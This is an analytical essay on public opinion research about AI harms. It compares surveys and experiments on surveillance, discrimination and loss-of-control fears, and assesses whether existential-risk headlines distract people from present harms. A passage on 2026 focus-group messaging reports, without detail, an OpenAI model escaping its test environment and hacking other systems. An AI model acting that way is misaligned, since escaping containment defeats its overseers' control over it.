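The study also included an experiment in which half the participants read only the short definitions, while the other half also read the longer descriptions, with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Travis M. suggests that participants may already have had stable views, or may have been so concerned that there was little room for an increase. Because both groups learned about all 16 dangers, the experiment can't show whether reading about one reduces concern about another. The result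 suggests that a few extra paragraphs of detail add little concern once people know what the danger is, although a study of this size could miss a small effect.

### Do politics and demographics predict worry?

In the Clearer Thinking study, a statistical model with 12 traits, including age, education, income and political views, explained only 8% of the variation in people's average concern. Women and people who considered themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned. Conservatives were about as concerned as progressives overall but worried somewhat less about inequality and discrimination.

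The partisan difference over discrimination is much clearer in the YouGov survey, where 70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on discrimination. The gap was smaller for the end of the human race, which concerned 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. The gap over discrimination is a problem for experiments that use discrimination to represent present harms in general, because Republicans who are unmoved by a warning about biased AI may still respond to one about surveillance.

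Worry about privacy is more evenly spread. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expected AI to harm privacy and data security. The share was between 64% and 72% in every age group, and nearly the same among heavy AI users (69%) and people who had not used AI in the past month (68%).

Attitudes to surveillance probably depend on who is watching. YouGov found that 71% of Republicans trusted law enforcement agencies at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, compared with 45% of Democrats. For the US government, the shares were 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

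Those answers date from Donald Trump's presidency, and partisan trust in government can reverse when the presidency changes parties. Pew Research Center found that between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Regulating AI is different from using it to spy on people, but a message about government surveillance may well persuade different voters under different presidents.

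### Surveillance already ranked high in 2018

Americans ranked surveillance near the top of their concerns about AI long before ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a survey of 2,000 American adults from 6 to 14 June 2018. For five of 13 problems that AI might cause, each respondent estimated how likely the problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years. They also rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it, from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important").

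Four problems scored highest on likelihood and importance together: AI-assisted surveillance, threats to data privacy, fake or harmful content online, and cyberattacks. Respondents thought a second group of problems was about 7% less likely on average, and slightly less important. That group included biased hiring systems and a problem called "value alignment", in which AI systems unintentionally act against their users' values, for instance by physically harming people. Respondents considered biased criminal-justice systems and "critical AI systems failures" even less likely.

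The last of these results is odd. The survey described a critical failure as an accident with military or infrastructure AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity, yet respondents rated it less important than value alignment, which sounded more like a robot injuring someone. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people rate a danger as less important when it seems unlikely.

The same habit could explain why extinction ranks so far below surveillance in YouGov's survey. It also suggests that a loss-of-control message may raise concern more by making rogue AI seem more likely than by dwelling on how terrible extinction would be, since most people already think it would be bad.

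News coverage may also have contributed to the 2018 ranking. Zhang and Dafoe point out that the media were reporting widely on privacy, surveillance, cyberattacks and online manipulation at the time, which would have made these issues more salient. But concern about surveillance and privacy was also high in the 2025 and 2026 polls, when much of the AI news was different, so the 2018 coverage can't be the whole explanation.

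The pattern by age has changed more. In 2018, 85% of Americans older than 73 considered each of the problems very important, compared with 40% of those younger than 38. In Pew's 2026 survey, younger adults were more pessimistic: 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. The two surveys asked different questions, but it is no longer safe to assume that older people are more worried about AI.

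All these polls sampled Americans, and the ranking of harms may differ in countries where people trust the state more or less. Zhang and Dafoe compared Americans with Europeans, using a 2017 survey for the European Union, and found that 82% of Americans and 88% of people in the EU agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Europeans were at least as cautious, but this doesn't show which danger concerned them most.

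### Which orderings hold in both formats?

Two more polls made people choose between AI harms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that, when asked whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or falling out of human control, voters leaned towards the economy.

The other poll compared AI with other political issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, so only about 2% thought it was likely and also named AI.

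The title of Jain's piece goes further than this evidence supports. Voters could name only two issues, so they may have left out many others they cared about, and some may have doubted that politicians could do much about AI. The result does show that AI can have low salience even among people who express alarm when asked about it. This finding also covers surveillance, since someone whose main political concern was AI surveillance could have named AI.

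Two orderings appear in both ratings and forced choices, while three others rest on ratings alone.

| Comparison | Separate ratings | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by people using AI or harm by AI acting on its own | Scams and authoritarian control rank above superintelligence in the study by Travis M. | Human use leads autonomous agents by 52% to 33% in the Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Economic harm or loss of control | Job losses rank 4th, ceding control 7th and superintelligence 13th in the study by Travis M. | Voters lean towards economic worries, according to the Foundation for American Innovation |
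| Surveillance or loss of control | Surveillance is higher in the studies by Travis M. and Zhang and Dafoe, and well above extinction in the YouGov survey | No direct choice |
| Surveillance or discrimination | Surveillance is higher in all three | No direct choice |
| Discrimination or loss of control | Unclear | No direct choice |

Economic harm does not always get the highest ratings. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. When most people rate both goals highly, only a forced choice is likely to show which they consider more important.

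Discrimination and loss of control are hard to rank against each other because the order depends on which version of each danger people rate. In YouGov's survey, worry about discrimination is 16 points higher than worry about the end of the human race. In the Clearer Thinking study, discrimination ranks between ceding control and superintelligence. In 2018, biased hiring was in the same group as value alignment, and biased criminal justice in the same group as catastrophic system failures.

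Quinnipiac's 52% to 33% result cannot substitute for the missing forced choice between surveillance and loss of control, because the option that 52% chose covers surveillance along with many other things people do with AI. A broad option attracts more people than any one of its parts. Suppose Quinnipiac had divided it into surveillance, weapons and fraud, and the 52% had split evenly among them. Each would have received about 17%, and autonomous agents, still at 33%, would have come first.

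## Does reading about rogue AI lower concern about present harms?

The most direct test of the distraction hypothesis is a set of three experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found no consistent evidence that headlines about existential risk make AI's present harms seem less likely or less serious. In one experiment, readers rated the impact of present harms lower, but the next, larger experiment did not replicate this result. The present harms that Hoes and Gilardi name, such as bias and job losses, do not include surveillance, so the results bear only indirectly on it.

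### How the experiments worked

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024 (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain on 21 May (Study 2), and 4,800 Americans on 13 June (Study 3). Nobody took part in more than one study.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

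Hoes and Gilardi changed their questions between studies. In Study 1, participants rated "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, which the researchers call AI's *capability*. They then realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood*, the chance that a harm will happen within ten years, and *impact*, how significant it would be if it did. Study 3 included all three measures.

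Participants in the first two studies rated one randomly chosen statement about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits. For immediate risks, one person might therefore have rated a statement about job losses and another a statement about bias. In Study 3, everyone rated all the statements.

None of the three measures records how worried people are. Someone could think job losses just as likely and damaging as before, yet worry about them less after reading about extinction. This limits what the experiments can show about the finite pool of worry.

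In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi presents the finding that attracted the most attention as evidence that respondents are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. But the Study 3 ratings show only that respondents thought AI more capable of causing present harms and thought those harms more likely. They rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally. The same objection appears in a LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which argues that people can consider an event less likely without being less concerned about it.

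People rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of bias or job losses, which is strange. They may have given lower ratings to outcomes they didn't believe in, as respondents seem to have done in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey.

### What the existential headlines changed

The table shows the estimated effect of the existential headlines on each average rating. The P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large, in either direction, if the headlines made no difference. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

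| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
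| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The rises of 0.28 and 0.25 are modest, about 6% or 7% of the five-point scale's range, but they show that people took in what they read. If the headlines had had no effect, the finding that they didn't distract people from present harms would have meant little.

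Six of the seven effects on concern about immediate risks are positive, contrary to the distraction hypothesis. Only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 clearly survives the adjustment, and it is a small spillover of concern from one danger to the others. The rise in Study 3 was smaller, and the evidence for it was much weaker. The LessWrong post's claim that the headlines clearly increase concern about immediate harms is therefore too strong.

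On the five-point capability scale, the rating of existential risks rose by 0.10 points more than that of immediate risks in Study 1 and by 0.13 more in Study 3. The invented example of ratings and ranks had the same pattern, but in these studies the difference was too small to reverse the order of the two risks.

### The correction for many hypotheses

Before collecting the data, Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses: 18 for Study 1, 27 for Study 2 and 24 for Study 3. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing their hypotheses after seeing the results, but it doesn't prevent the false positives that come from testing so many. If all 69 effects were zero, three or four would still be expected to meet the usual standard for significance, a P value below 0.05, by chance.

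The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each P value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. Hoes and Gilardi must have used something milder, because Bonferroni would have turned Study 3's P of 0.45 into 1, and they report 0.67. The article's main text does not name their method, but the numbers fit a common one called Benjamini–Hochberg, which is meant to limit the share of false positives among results called significant. It sorts the P values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. With 24 tests, a P of 0.45 ranked sixteenth would become 0.45 × 24 ÷ 16, or about 0.67. If a larger P value produces a smaller adjusted value, the method uses that adjusted value instead.

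Corrections like this make effects harder to detect. That is cautious when a study claims to have found an effect, but this study's main conclusion is that there is no distraction effect, and the correction makes that conclusion easier to reach. Study 2's fall of 0.42 easily passed the usual test before the adjustment and narrowly failed it afterwards. A defender of the distraction hypothesis could reasonably object that it was the main hypothesis under test, so the other 26 hypotheses in Study 2 shouldn't have made its test stricter.

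The same correction weakened the evidence for spillover in Study 3, raising P from 0.02 to 0.22, so it didn't favour one side. Still, narrowly missing the 0.05 threshold, with a P of 0.051, is a poor basis for deciding whether people were distracted. The largest fall in concern consistent with the data is more useful.

### How large a fall could Study 3 have missed?

A P value of 0.45 does not show that the headlines had no effect on the perceived impact of immediate risks, because a very small or imprecise study could produce the same P value even if the true effect were large. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and readers can calculate an approximate one from the two published numbers.

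1. A P value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another.
2. The estimate is 0.11, so the standard error is about 0.11 ÷ 0.755, or 0.146.
3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 0.29.
4. The interval therefore runs from about −0.18 to 0.40.

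Study 3 thus makes an average fall of more than about 0.18 points unlikely. That is a small change on a scale from 1 to 10, equivalent to 18 in every 100 readers lowering their answer by one point and the rest not changing theirs. The fall of 0.42 from Study 2 is well outside the interval. The interval includes both a fall of 0.1 and a rise of 0.3, so Study 3 can't rule out a slight distraction or an increase in concern.

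The same calculation gives intervals of about −0.2 to 0.3 for likelihood and −0.1 to 0.4 for capability on the ten-point scale. Study 3 is therefore precise enough to provide evidence against more than a small average fall on any of the three measures.

The average would not change if the headlines made some people take job losses less seriously and an equal number take them more seriously. Finding out whether the headlines distracted a particular group, such as people who already feared rogue AI, would require results for that group.

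### What happened in Study 2?

The 0.42-point fall is the best evidence for distraction in the three experiments. The estimates from Studies 2 and 3 differ by 0.53 points, which is more than chance would readily explain. Their average, weighted towards the more precise estimate, is a fall of a little under 0.2 points, with an interval that only just reaches zero.

That average is hard to interpret, though, because the studies differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and they may have reacted differently. Study 2 also had people rate a single immediate risk, while Study 3 had them rate every one.

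Another possibility is that the headlines changed how people used the scale. After reading about the end of humanity, a person might save the top score for extinction and lower job losses from 8 to 7, without thinking job losses any less harmful than before. This could partly explain the difference between the studies. The control group in Study 3, like everyone else in the study, rated all the existential statements and so had many catastrophes to compare job losses with, while the control group in Study 2 rated only one. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by asking about immediate harms before participants see any question about existential ones.

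The other result from Study 2 also complicates the case for distraction. On average, the group that rated the impact of immediate risks lower rated those risks as more likely, by 0.36 points. The evidence for this increase is weaker, but if both changes were real, existential headlines made present harms seem less serious but more likely, and it isn't obvious which change affects people's concern more.

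### Five headlines, read once

The experiments tested the immediate effect of reading five headlines. The distraction hypothesis is mostly about the effect of a subject dominating the news for months, which a brief exposure may be too weak to reproduce.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey experiment in which researchers at the university told some Americans that AI capable of replacing many kinds of workers would arrive in 2026, told others that it would arrive in 2030 or 2060, and told a control group nothing about timing. Even the 2026 forecast did little to make people worry about losing their jobs. Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". If reading about automation barely changes how much people worry about it, reading about extinction is unlikely to change that worry much either. When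 a short experiment finds that reading about extinction doesn't distract people from present harms, the reason may partly be that these beliefs are hard to change.

A ceiling effect could explain why the spillover was so small, but not why Study 3 found no distraction, because high ratings of immediate risks still have plenty of room to fall.

Longer exposure can change opinions about existential risk more than headlines do, at least among newcomers. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a one-hour Harvard event about a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

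| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

These people chose to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and there was no control group. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-authored the study. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report a higher risk afterward. The main problem for the distraction hypothesis is that the survey had no questions about present harms, so it can't show whether an hour of argument made people care more or less about biased hiring.

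Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for gender and political ideology, but that doesn't make the samples typical of the public in other ways. People who take surveys online for money may well have read more about AI than the average adult. If readers who know more about AI are less affected by headlines, as the pattern by familiarity suggests, the experiments would understate how headlines affect everyone else. Random assignment wouldn't correct this bias, because it only makes the groups comparable with each other.

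A reader of the LessWrong post suggested that the findings might hold for people with a superficial interest in AI but not for those committed to one side of the debate over its dangers, some of whom openly dismiss the other side's concerns. The experiments don't contradict this. Activists may already have decided which danger matters, and they have a disproportionate influence on policy.

### Headlines from 2024

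All three studies took place in the first half of 2024, when stories about AI escaping human control were mostly predictions. Some later stories described real events. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious showed messages about AI to focus groups of conservatives and liberals. It replaced warnings from technology executives with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that people who had thought catastrophe implausible now found it believable. These were small group discussions without random assignment, and the researchers also changed other parts of the script.

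If a real incident is more convincing than a prediction, the same experiment today might raise ratings of existential risk by much more than a quarter of a point. That would be a stronger test of whether existential risk distracts people from present harms, because if people have a finite pool of worry, a large new worry should displace other concerns most visibly, and the 2024 headlines produced only a small one.

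### Did priorities change?

Hoes and Gilardi write that immediate harms remained people's top priorities even after they read about existential threats. The results in the article's main text are all ratings, which measure priority only indirectly. A person can rate job losses as more likely than a catastrophe and still want the government to deal with the catastrophe first.

The researchers collected other measures that come closer to answering this question. Across the studies they recorded 19 outcomes, including how people ranked the risks by impact and by likelihood, whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, and, in Study 2, whether they supported various AI policies. They also asked how important other social issues were, which would help show whether fear of AI displaces worries unrelated to AI. The main text reports no results for these measures. The missing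 results on support for particular policies are especially important because ratings can't substitute for them.

Ranking harms by likelihood or impact isn't the same as choosing which to tackle first. An experimenter could measure that choice directly, for example by having people divide a fixed budget between preventing biased decisions and keeping AI under human control.

No version of this experiment could test the claims about institutions that usually accompany the distraction hypothesis. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes among these the claim that political leaders turn their legislative proposals towards future AI. That could be true whether or not newspaper readers change their ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* sets the experiments beside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who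 argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible. The experimental results and this argument could both be right. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

### Do present harms distract from rogue AI?

Another reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that the published finding covers only the effect of existential headlines, which did not consistently lower ratings of immediate risks. It doesn't show whether headlines about immediate risks change ratings of existential risks. Reading about a biased hiring system might make extinction seem far-fetched by comparison. It might also make AI systems in general seem harder to control.

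Hoes and Gilardi collected the data needed to measure how reading about immediate risks affects concern about existential ones, because one group read only headlines about immediate risks and all participants rated existential risks. A chart in the article shows how each group in Study 3 rated existential risks, but the main text gives no estimate or P value for this effect. The researchers have put their data and code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so others can calculate it without a new experiment.

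The answer helps determine whether framings compete. The effect could run in only one direction, so that warnings about rogue AI do no harm to campaigns against biased systems, but those campaigns make it harder to interest people in rogue AI.

### Later experiments

The closest later work examines parts of the question but doesn't repeat the original design. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* reports that learning about social networks used only by AI agents made people, especially heavy AI users, see AI as more of an existential threat. This supports the finding that a short text can raise existential concern. It also gives some reason to doubt that familiarity makes people's views harder to change, although using AI a lot is different from knowing the arguments about extinction.

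*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that measured people's attitudes to loss of control and to the replacement of workers before and after they read packets of text about AI. Asking the same people about both dangers is the right way to study whether concern about one crowds out concern about the other. But the experiment was designed to test the effect of language that makes AI seem human, not to compare warnings about different dangers.

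### Would the result hold for surveillance?

The finding that headlines about existential risk cause little distraction comes from ratings of harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Concern about surveillance may also hold steady, because people already worry about it a great deal, and research on climate change during the pandemic suggests that familiar worries are hard to dislodge.

The small spillover in Study 1 might not extend to surveillance. Headlines about rogue AI portray the machine as the danger and its owners as having lost control of it. A reader who accepts this picture might easily become more suspicious of a hiring system that rejects people because of their race, since that system is also doing something its owner didn't ask for. But an AI that monitors citizens for the police is doing what it was built to do. Readers who come to see AI itself as the threat might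 even pay less attention to the people who use it.

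## How do people respond to messages about AI surveillance and discrimination?

People approve less of a surveillance system when they learn that the government could use it against protesters, and less of face recognition when they learn that it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. These effects vary a lot in size, and some messages about surveillance increase support for it. The experiments measured attitudes to a particular technology or decision, but none measured whether people also became more or less worried about AI escaping human control. They therefore don't show whether messages about surveillance and discrimination compete with warnings about loss of control.

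### A government platform that can identify protesters

In *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) tested one surveillance message in five countries. They surveyed 1,000 people online in each of Estonia, Germany, Turkey and the United States in September 2022, and 2,462 Russians by telephone that October.

Participants first heard or read about a "unified state digital archive" that would store data about all citizens and make dealings with the government easier. In a second question, they learned that the archive could combine this data with other sources, such as security cameras, to find and prosecute people who "violate law and order". Karpa and Rochlitz randomly varied the example of a lawbreaker. The control group got no example, while other participants were told about someone who had broken a playground bench, someone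 who had joined an unauthorised protest, or both. In every example, the punishment was a temporary ban from public transport.

The table shows the share of people who approved of the platform, or the direction of the change where only that is clear.

| Country | No example | Broken bench | Unauthorised protest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 74.8% | No clear change | Clear fall | No clear change |
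| Russia | 70.1% | 67.3% | 45.9% | 59.6% |
| Turkey | 66.7% | No clear change | Clear fall | No clear change |
| Germany | 65.9% | No clear change | Clear fall | No clear change |
| United States | 45.9% | No clear change | About 41%, not a clear fall | No clear change |

In Russia, the bench and protest scenarios show most clearly how the offence affects approval, because the platform and punishment are the same in both. Approval was 21 percentage points lower for the protest. Most Russian respondents accepted a system that holds data on everyone and bans vandals from the bus, but fewer than half accepted its use against dissent. Russian authorities forbid all protests against the government, so any such protest is "unauthorised".

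Mentioning the bench as well as the protest recovered more than half of the lost approval. Karpa and Rochlitz suggest that this reassured people that the platform was not mainly for political repression. If so, campaigners who describe a surveillance system's legitimate uses along with its abuses will probably persuade fewer people to oppose it.

Karpa and Rochlitz report that the protest example in Russia had an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which they call small to medium. That looks too low for a 24-point fall in approval, which would be about 0.6 standard deviations if opinions followed a bell curve. They probably standardised the treatment variable as well as the answers, and leaving the treatment variable unstandardised gives about 0.55. If so, the protest example had a much bigger effect than the one-sentence warning about the end of humanity that Bingaman and colleagues tested.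 But Bingaman and colleagues asked about AI as a whole, and it is easier to change someone's opinion of a single unfamiliar platform.

People who approved of their government's direction tended to like the platform more, as did Russians who got their news mainly from state-controlled media. But the protest example reduced approval about as much among followers of state media as among people who relied on online news.

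People in an autocracy may not tell a stranger on the telephone that they oppose a government project, so these survey results need some caution. Karpa and Rochlitz reply that Russia's approval rate was in the middle of the five countries, which suggests that Russians were no less honest than anyone else. This isn't conclusive, because their true approval could have been much lower. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an experiment in Kazakhstan which found that people express political views less freely when they think the state is watching. This fear would probably be strongest among Russians who had just heard about protesters, and if so, their approval fell by more than the survey measured.

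Research in China points the same way. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combines a survey experiment with 50 interviews, reports that telling people about digital control reduced their support for it, more so for surveillance than for censorship. The information only slightly strengthened negative emotions but greatly weakened positive ones. In terms of the finite pool of worry, a message that mostly makes people less comfortable with surveillance, without frightening them much, adds little new worry that could displace an old one. Two other Chinese experiments, with more than 2,000 respondents in total, found that support fell most for more intrusive measures, such as phone tracking.

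### Why was the American result weaker?

Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* puts the fall in the United States at about five points. If the 1,000 Americans were spread evenly across the four groups, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about nine points. The data therefore fit anything from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about four, so they don't show that Americans are indifferent to the surveillance of protesters. Americans also approved of the platform much less to begin with, perhaps because many already expected the government to misuse it.

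Age explains part of the result. Among Americans who heard about protesters, approval of the platform ranged from 33% among those under 30 to 51% among those over 60. Older Americans liked the platform more when they heard that it could identify protesters, which Karpa and Rochlitz found in no other country. In Turkey, people over 60 reacted more negatively than younger people did. Karpa suggests that young Americans who grew up with Black Lives Matter and climate strikes see themselves as potential targets. That is plausible, but the researchers looked at age to make sense of a weak overall result, and probably fewer than a hundred people in each age group heard about protesters.

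Political differences were small in the protest condition, where 43% of liberals and 40% of conservatives approved of the platform, but the two groups reacted differently to the protest example. It reduced approval among liberals, so their approval must have been higher than 43% without it. Liberals may have trusted the government more because Joe Biden was president at the time. ID Tech Wire's *Are Democrats and Republicans That Far Apart on Facial Recognition?* describes surveys from 2020 and 2021 by Dooley, Goetzen and Redmiles, who concluded that Americans' views of government surveillance depend more on fear of the other party than on a principle about privacy. Karpa also points out that an "unauthorized" protest may have reminded Democrats of the attack on the Capitol and Republicans of Black Lives Matter.

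Americans can sound more tolerant of surveillance when the question describes a milder form of it. Pew Research Center's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police* (2022) reports that, in a November 2021 survey, majorities of every racial and ethnic group surveyed favoured police use of face recognition to monitor protests. Only about 41% approved of the platform Karpa and Rochlitz described, possibly because it held data on everyone and punished people for taking part in protests.

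All these answers are several years old. Karpa writes that immigration agents now scan people's faces with an app and use location data to track protesters, so a platform that was hypothetical in 2022 would remind many Americans of real events today.

### How many messages does "surveillance" cover?

Campaigners might warn about other things besides the use of surveillance against protesters. Researchers at the University of Texas designed an experiment with seven short paragraphs about AI surveillance and a control group that reads none of them. The last column of the table, which does not come from the researchers, is an interpretation of what a persuaded reader might want.

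| Subject | Main point of the paragraph | What a persuaded reader might want |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | AI surveillance may break treaties that protect privacy | A ban or strict limits |
| Expanding use | Measures for emergencies often become routine | Narrow purposes and expiry dates |
| Security | Surveillance can make cities and borders safer | Few limits |
| China | Chinese companies supply the technology to 63 countries, and China might exploit it | Limits on foreign suppliers |
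| Dissidents | Police can use it to identify protesters and harass journalists | Protection for political activity |
| Unreliability and discrimination | Face recognition makes more errors with women and minorities | Accuracy tests, or a pause until it improves |
| Innovation | Heavy regulation could prevent useful inventions | Light regulation |

The plan was to ask people whether they would support new regulation and take political action to get it, first in a student pilot and then in representative American and British samples. The poster describing the experiment contains no results, so it can't show which paragraph works best.

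The seven paragraphs are all labeled surveillance messages, but they make different arguments. Two give reasons to leave the technology alone. Another combines surveillance with discrimination, and the one about China could persuade someone to oppose Chinese cameras but not domestically made ones. An experiment comparing "surveillance" with "loss of control" could get quite different results depending on which paragraph represented surveillance.

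Adding AI to traffic cameras can also make people less willing to accept them. *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected 720 responses to an online survey in China, Europe and the United States. Each participant rated three systems. In the first, human operators watched the footage. In the second, AI analysed it and reported violations to officers. The third also used face recognition to put offenders' photographs, names and identity numbers on roadside screens. In all three regions, people liked the human-operated system best and the public shaming system least, although Chinese participants accepted both AI systems more than Europeans and Americans did.

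Wang and colleagues described the same kind of cameras and stored footage in each case, so the preference for human operators probably reflects people's views of AI. They may expect AI to monitor more efficiently or make more errors, or they may simply dislike machines. The first is a worry about surveillance, but the other two are closer to a worry about AI itself, which a warning about rogue AI might strengthen. The study recruited some participants through personal contacts and referrals, so the ratings may not represent public opinion in any of the three regions.

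### Who is watching, the state or a company?

Americans have become much more likely to see technology companies as a bigger threat than the government. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters in which 52% chose Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future and 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% chose technology companies and 58% chose the government.

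The change is more impressive than the five-point lead, which could be due to chance. Each share has a margin of error of three points, so the margin for the gap between them is about six points. Donald Trump was president both times, so a change of party in the White House does not explain the shift. Very conservative voters still chose big government, by 11 points, while Republicans as a whole were evenly split.

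This was a forced choice, so voters who switched to Big Tech may be just as worried about the government as they were in 2019. The question also didn't mention surveillance, so some voters may have been thinking of data centres, which 67% did not want in their area, or of the economic power of large companies. When Fox News asked voters to describe their feelings about AI in their own words, 2% mentioned privacy and regulation and 1% mentioned fears out of science fiction, so few voters seem to think first of surveillance or rogue AI.

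When asked about personal data in 2019, Americans were more concerned about companies than about the government. *Understanding Attitudes Toward Police Surveillance* (Conrey and Haney, 2024) cites a Pew survey from that year in which 79% of Americans were concerned about the data companies collect on them and 64% about the data the government collects. Fox News found more fear of government than of technology companies in the same year, so its question is a poor way to measure whose surveillance worries people more.

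Conrey and Haney asked 299 Americans in July 2022 to rate ten kinds of police surveillance and twelve kinds of private surveillance from 1 ("totally unacceptable") to 5 ("totally acceptable"). The average ratings were nearly identical, at 3.35 for police surveillance and 3.27 for private surveillance, but the ratings of particular practices differed far more.

| Practice | Who watches | Average rating |
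|---|---|---|
| Cameras to monitor childminders and cleaners | Private citizens | 4.31 |
| Public security cameras | Police | 4.20 |
| Home security cameras with face recognition | Private citizens | 3.77 |
| Face recognition applied to public camera footage | Police | 3.24 |
| Predicting which people will commit crimes | Police | 2.83 |
| Software that monitors employees working from home | Employers | 2.68 |
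| Social media data used for targeted advertising | Technology companies | 2.62 |

People seem to care about the purpose of surveillance and who is being watched at least as much as whether the watcher is public or private. They readily accepted a camera pointed at their own cleaner, but not software that monitors them at work. Fewer people start out in favour of surveillance by employers or advertisers than by the police, so messages about it may meet less resistance.

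People who accepted private surveillance also tended to accept police surveillance, even after Conrey and Haney accounted for characteristics such as age, education and attitudes to the law. This fits the idea that concern spreads from one kind of surveillance to another, but a general attitude to being watched could produce the same pattern. Race did not predict acceptance of police surveillance. Politics may have, but the evidence was not quite strong enough to rule out chance. More than half of the sample was liberal, which limits what the study can show about party differences.

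### Are people less angry when an algorithm discriminates?

It is easy to blame a police officer or manager who orders surveillance, but when an AI system discriminates, there may be no obvious person to blame. In eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that participants felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*). The studies had more than 3,900 participants from Canada, Norway and the United States, according to Gaskell's *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*.

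People were also less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm, rather than its employees, had discriminated, and they gave it less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality. Bigman and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that people get angry at prejudice and don't think a machine has the motives that prejudice requires. Greater knowledge of AI did not remove the effect in a study of more than 150 Norwegian technology workers. But people were more outraged when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm, which gave them someone to blame.

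*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) makes it harder to argue that people are calmer about algorithms because they think machines can't be prejudiced. In its four studies, with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding about outrage, since people could see a machine as sexist and still be angrier with a sexist manager.

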